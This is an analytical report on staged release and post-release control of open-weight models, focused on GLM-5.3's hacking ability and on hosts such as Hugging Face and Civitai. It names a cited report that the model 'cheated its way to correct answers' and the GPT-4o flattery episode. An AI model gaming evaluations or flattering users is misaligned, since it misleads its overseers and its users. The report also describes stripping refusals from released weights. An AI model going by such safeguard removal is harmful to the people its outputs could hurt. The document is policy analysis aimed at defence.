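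Lambert returned to the subject on October 30, after a run of serious software flaws that some people had begun calling "Black October". He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes software companies now face. He also described a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so Lambert thinks a model's ability to find flaws will lead to damage more slowly than its test scores suggest.

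## Case reports of staged release and of action by hosts

GLM-5.3 is also a rare example of a developer delaying the public release of a model's weights for safety reasons. In August 2026, Z.ai gave selected security partners access about two weeks before the public. Within days of the public release, a startup was selling a version with most of the refusals removed. By then Z.ai could do very little about it. Most of the remaining control lay with the companies that host models, which have used it unevenly.

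### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company had trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai then decided to hold back the weights for two weeks, for further testing and stronger safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay.

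Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend such a large jump in its ability to exploit them. Developers therefore also need to test for abilities they did not mean to train.

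Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights, while offering GLM-5.3 through subscriptions that started at $18 a month. KrASIA reports, however, that the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for selected partners and verified users. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training is part of the downloadable weights. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

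The weights came out at the end of August. On August 31, a startup called Abliteration launched a commercial model based on GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, Sun Media reported. The company advertises it for offensive security work, red-teaming and testing AI agents, and says it still refuses to write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were turning dangerous abilities into products without any regulation.

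CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In an assessment published on September 29, Anthropic's researchers got working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) and found the model's safeguards weak. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But CAISI has no such interest, and two later groups also found either a large increase in ability or a record result for an open model.

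Irregular, an AI security company, tested the released GLM-5.3 model on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

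The other was Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose experience shows the risk of testing a model in a hurry. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that in the institute's first run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never submitted its work to the scoring tool. After the institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

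GLM-5.3 also reached the most serious level of control over the program on eight flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. If the Japanese institute had faced a two-week deadline and accepted its first result, it would have reported that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. CAISI's score was higher still, at about 9.8 points, but CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute allowed only one.

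The Japanese result is also limited because the institute attacked the JavaScript engine alone, without the other protections in a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions in training. Irregular found signs of such memorisation in a separate test of whether GLM-5.3 could spot flaws planted in open-source code, where memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Memorised exploits still work against computers whose owners have not installed updates, but they are weaker evidence that the model can find new flaws.

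### What the two weeks achieved

Z.ai's main evidence that it helped defenders is a count of 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) says the flaws were found in trials with two universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical or high risk, while the other report describes them as medium to high risk.

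Z.ai announced the total on launch day, so it covers only work done before the delay. Axios also credits Z.ai's GLM models in general with finding the flaws, which may include older models. To show what the two weeks achieved, Z.ai would have to publish the number of flaws that its partners found and the number that software makers fixed between August 14 and the release of the weights.

Some defenders did use the time. Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects with a GLM model if their maintainers asked. According to an August article on traeai, the chief executive of Vercel, an American web hosting company, said his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs in websites. We can't tell from either example how many vulnerabilities were fixed.

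A two-week delay is short by the standards of the software industry, where researchers who report a flaw privately often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Users then have to install the fix. The delay could have helped a company that already had a list of flaws and a team working on them, but not a hospital that updates its systems every few months.

Closed models gave defenders a much longer head start. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In their view, GLM-5.3 brought comparable exploit-building ability to a model without meaningful safeguards. On that account, defenders had more than four months, and Z.ai's delay added two weeks at the end. The 10,000 figure includes flaws that were found but not fixed, so it also overstates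 how much safer anybody became.

The delay was less useful for outside scrutiny, because CAISI's assessment came more than two weeks after the weights were public, too late to affect the release. Despite Z.ai's work on safeguards, the downloadable model did not reliably refuse to help attackers. Moonshot waited a similar time before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so short delays may be becoming normal among Chinese developers. These delays would be more useful if developers gave independent testers access on the first day and waited for their results before releasing the weights.

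### What each stage can reveal

Z.ai set a date for its release. Thinking Machines proposes instead that a developer widen access only when the evidence supports it, and accepts that a model may never reach the last stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access for vetted defenders | Flaws in widely used software that need patches, and likely kinds of misuse | All five post-release controls, over a small group whose identity it knows |
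| Monitored public service | What a much larger group asks for, and how well the safeguards hold up | All five controls, over people it mostly doesn't know |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What the model can learn from other people's data, and whether its refusals survive | It can watch use, keep its guardrails and revoke access, but users can make the model do more |
| Public weights | Uses and changes that nobody predicted, if the people responsible publish them | Control over its own online service and almost none over downloaded copies |

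In hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, because it sells such a service, called Tinker. Still, Z.ai would have learned the most from this stage, because a startup altered GLM-5.3 almost as soon as it could. Thinking Machines also wants vetted safety researchers to have direct access to the weights under controlled conditions, since researchers studying open models discovered how shallow refusal training is.

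When a developer has announced that the weights will follow a monitored stage, someone planning a serious attack can wait two weeks and then run the model unobserved. Monitoring is more likely to reveal careless misuse and everyday faults, such as the flattery that came to light after OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Those faults matter in a lightly filtered model because its developer needs to know how it treats people in distress.

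The version on the monitored service also has to match the version that people will download. Z.ai's service screened requests and restricted its most sensitive functions, so Z.ai could learn little from the logs about how strangers would use GLM-5.3 without those safeguards. A developer who plans to publish a model with few refusals should offer the same model during the trial, block only the most dangerous requests, and record which others a separate filter would have blocked.

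Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should be required before a model moves from one stage to the next. Until somebody does, a developer could at least announce its own conditions in advance. For a model like GLM-5.3, it might require that two outside groups finish testing the model and that the makers of the most widely used affected software release fixes.

### Vetted access without an end date

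Anthropic has no plan to publish the weights of Mythos 5, its less restricted model for security work. The general public gets Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards on hacking, and organisations must register to use Mythos 5. OpenAI has a similar rule for its most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these permanent restrictions with Z.ai's temporary ones.

Vetted access lets a developer offer a model with few refusals and still keep every post-release control, including the ability to withdraw the model completely. Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that the US government's June order against Anthropic forced the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide. Defenders who had passed Anthropic's checks also lost access.

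Vetting also shuts out people with good reasons to use the model. It favours established companies that can prove who they are and apply before they need help. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have no organisation to register, and a researcher may not qualify because of the country they are in. The partners Z.ai named were all large Chinese security firms and universities.

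Emergencies are especially awkward, as Hugging Face's staff found during the July break-in. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's own site, Boudier (2026) concludes from it that security teams should set up an open model on their own machines before they need it. A team could instead apply in advance for vetted access to a stronger model, but it would then have to send the attacker's data and any stolen passwords to an outside company, which Hugging Face wanted to avoid.

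Some people whom vetting excludes could benefit from the model without having access to it. Z.ai's scanning service gives maintainers a list of bugs in their own code, which is most of what they want, and gives attackers very little. A developer unsure about releasing weights could start with such a service.

An article in Lawfare argues that all such restrictions will eventually fail. It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and recommends that governments put more effort into securing their systems and less into guardrails and export bans. The prediction that open models will catch up is well supported, but access limits are still useful because they provide time to secure systems, as long as someone does that work in the meantime.

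### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy also forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face can remove a model or close an account, and a user who disagrees can complain by email.

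ConductAtlas notes that before uploading anything others could use to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material, Hugging Face users must take steps to reduce that risk. This is close to a duty to prepare a release responsibly, but it covers only those two harms. Hugging Face also reserves the right to judge new kinds of risk case by case but, as ConductAtlas points out, gives no criteria or procedure for these decisions.

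None of these rules forbids a model merely because it lacks refusals. The ban on hacking tools depends on what a model was designed for, and a model that answers every question was not necessarily designed for crime. This distinction is defensible because security staff and novelists also use such models, but it is hard to apply because two models with almost identical abilities can have very different descriptions.

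In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 derivative with its refusals removed and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other accounts offered models they openly described as built for offensive security. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

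This pattern suggests that Hugging Face acts on individual complaints or press attention and doesn't search for similar models, though only the company could confirm that. Uploaders risk having a model removed if they honestly label it as suitable for attack work, but apparently not if they call it "unrestricted". If hosts judge models by their labels, developers will write vaguer model cards, which will be less useful to the people who rely on them.

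Hugging Face would do better to judge a model by what it can do and whom its uploader is offering it to. For example, it could accept a derivative for security professionals if the card includes test results and the uploader restricts downloads, and refuse any model whose card advertises ransomware capabilities, regardless of the model's name.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the modified models to everyone is different. He is right that convenience matters, but taking down one modified model achieves little while close substitutes stay on the same site.

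### Gated downloads

That uploader's second GLM-5.3 derivative is gated, so visitors must accept conditions before they can download the files. On Hugging Face, uploaders write the conditions and can either approve each request by hand or let the site approve everyone who agrees.

An automatic gate stops almost nobody, because someone planning to attack a hospital can falsely promise not to misuse the model and can easily invent an account name and email address. Manual approval is stronger if somebody checks the applicants, but few hobbyists have time to do so. Both kinds of gate fail once one approved user uploads the files elsewhere, and repackaged copies already outnumber originals by more than two to one in the 10a Labs count.

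A gate is more useful for reaching honest users, as the Apertus team does with its updates, than for stopping criminals. A developer could also learn from the applications who wants the model and for what purpose, which download counts do not show. These are good enough reasons to gate a lightly filtered model, provided the developer does not present the gate as protection against criminals.

### Nudification tools

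The clearest breaches of Hugging Face's rules involve image tools, because their purpose is seldom in doubt. On June 25, 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. None of the tools had an age check. They were small add-ons that adapt an image model to depict a particular person, and their file names showed they were for use with a model known for pornography.

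Hugging Face already knew about the problem because Transformer and the news site 404 Media had found hundreds of similar tools aimed at female celebrities a year earlier, and the company had removed some of them. Most of the uploaders Transformer identified in 2025 still seemed to have accounts in June 2026, although some or all of their content was gone. Removing files but leaving the accounts open did not stop new, similar tools from appearing on the site.

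*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a July audit by AI Forensics, examined Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people can run a model in a web browser without downloading anything. Researchers prompted each of the nine most prominent image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked the requests.

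The researchers also set up their own Spaces, which they did not advertise for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise someone, and nearly 7% involved a minor. These figures come from a few test pages and may not hold for the whole site, but they are unusually direct evidence of what people try to do with an unfiltered tool.

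This record is harder to excuse for Spaces than it would be for downloads, because a Space runs on a server. Its operator can therefore check every request and result, much as the operator of a closed model can. Hugging Face reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. In a letter published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain this claim and to say how many tools it had removed.

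AI Forensics offered a partial answer in August, when it built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Testing each app once and rechecking it when its operator changes the model is a much smaller job than screening every request, which was the subject of Hugging Face's claim. The prototype shows that the company could find many of the worst tools without waiting for journalists, though it does not prove that the method would work at full scale or catch an operator who tries to hide what an app does.

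### Civitai and Ollama

In May 2025 Civitai, the image-model site where researchers found most of the deepfake variants, took the broader step of announcing a ban on models that depict real people. The site had faced years of criticism without imposing such a ban, and 404 Media reported that the pressure to do so came from payment processors.

Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed the models. Its users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban therefore moved much of the material to a site that also forbade it but enforced its rules less strictly. The ban still did some good, because some of the models probably disappeared and casual visitors to Civitai could no longer stumble on the rest. But the notice period gave users time to copy the models. A host that plans to remove dangerous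 models should keep private copies for appeals and take the public ones down immediately.

Many applications rely on Ollama's ready-to-use models, including the Dolphin family, so its choice of what to list and recommend probably affects more people than the deletion of an obscure page on Hugging Face. Ollama could also warn users about missing refusals when they install a model. Users could still get the files from another site.

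### Licences, withdrawal and replacement

A licence gives a developer a legal claim against someone who misuses a model, but only if the licence forbids the misuse and the developer can find the person. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Anyone may therefore alter either model to refuse less and sell the result.

A stricter licence would work best against a company like Abliteration, which has a name, a product and customers, but would do nothing about an anonymous uploader in an unknown country. EU law lets a developer forbid uses that seriously endanger public safety without losing the open-source exemption. A narrow clause against selling the model for unauthorised attacks would therefore have little downside for a developer, though someone would still have to be willing to sue to enforce it.

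Hosts can enforce a licence more cheaply than courts can, but they may do so selectively. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice, while models that imitated Joe Biden's voice stayed up. The co-founder cited the site's rule against impersonation and the terms of the underlying software, which forbade political uses.

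Withdrawing a model is least effective when people want it and know it is about to disappear, as Civitai discovered. It works better when the model is new and few people have copied it. A developer who finds a serious fault in the first hours after release should therefore stop downloads immediately, then investigate. The decision is easier if the model card already states what would trigger a withdrawal.

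Replacing a released model depends on giving people a reason to switch. Many users of GLM-5.2 presumably moved to GLM-5.3 because it was better at coding. A developer can therefore include safety corrections in an upgrade that people already want. This fails with users who chose a model because it doesn't refuse requests, since a more cautious version is worse for their purposes. An upgrade can also increase risk, as GLM-5.3 was much more capable of building exploits than the model it replaced.

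### Reporting incidents

Most of the removals described here followed an outside report. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the public a link for reporting content on Hugging Face. Its *Hugging Face* page notes that the company says it removes models that breach its policies. The page also mentions that the company partners with the security firm Protect AI, which scans uploaded models for malicious code. The scan protects people who download a model, but not the people they might harm with it.

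Public incident databases do not yet fill the gap. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises the AI Forensics findings and classifies them as an incident that had already caused harm. An AI system wrote the summary from news coverage, so the entry makes the case easier to find but adds no facts. A database built this way will miss any misuse that journalists do not hear about, including most of what happens on private computers.

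Victims struggle to supply the missing reports. A woman who discovers a fake nude image of herself seldom knows which model produced it or where it came from. Hassan asked Hugging Face how such a person could notify the company. A good reporting form would accept the image or the tool's web address and leave the host to identify the model.

Developers also need a way to receive reports about derivatives of their models, because a host that removes one may never tell them. A list of the GLM-5.3 derivatives that Hugging Face received complaints about could have helped Z.ai plan the safeguards for its next release.

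### Tracing models

Tracing tools are meant to identify a model's origin after others have altered, renamed or copied it. In one approach, the developer watermarks the weights by training in a hidden trait, such as an unusual answer to a secret question, and later checks whether a suspected copy or derivative has it. This could help prove that a company built its product from the developer's model without acknowledging it.

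Outsiders cannot check a watermark on a model they have no access to, and later training or merging can weaken the watermark. Casper and colleagues list tracing among the unsolved problems. They say its purpose is to help people study where open models end up and what effects they have, which is a more modest aim than catching individual offenders. Even a perfect watermark would identify the parent model, not the person using the derivative.

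Researchers have had more success inferring a model's ancestry. Lin and colleagues started with a small set of labelled examples and followed records of which models and datasets people had used to make others, which led them to more than 11,000 models without safeguards. Their method works only where those records exist. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* compares the models' weights instead, so it can help when an uploader has not named the parent model, but it still requires the weight files.

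A host has the files for everything it stores, so it could combine these methods. It might use ancestry to pick out likely derivatives without safeguards, then run an automatic test like the AI Forensics prototype on that much smaller group. When it removed one model, it could also search for near copies. Hugging Face could have done this in October with existing tools, since the remaining GLM-5.3 derivatives had the parent's name in their titles.

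Tracing becomes much harder once a model leaves the host. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers running an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers. The cloud company might notice the unusual activity and shut the machines down, but the model's developer would see none of it.

Some control over an open model therefore remains after release. Organisations other than the developer hold most of it, and each can act only on the machines, accounts or files it manages.

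| Control | Who can still exercise it | How completely |
|---|---|---|
| Watching use | Companies that offer the model online, including Space operators; cloud companies, to a lesser extent | Potentially all requests on their own service. Hosts see only downloads of weights, and nobody sees use on a private computer |
| Blocking requests | Whoever runs the model | Fully on a service whose operator chooses to filter, but only 3% of the Spaces in the AI Forensics review showed any check on outputs. NIST (2026) warns that people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards |
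| Suspending users | Online services can close customers' accounts; hosts can close uploaders' accounts; an uploader with a manual gate can refuse applicants | Cuts off that account. The person keeps any downloaded files and may open another account |
| Correcting the model | The developer, for the official version; the maker of each derivative, for that derivative | Reaches only people who choose to update. A gated download helps the developer contact them |
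| Withdrawing the model | The developer or uploader; the host; a government that orders either to act | Ends downloads from one page or site. Existing copies still work, and people may upload them elsewhere, as they did with more than 5,000 Civitai models |
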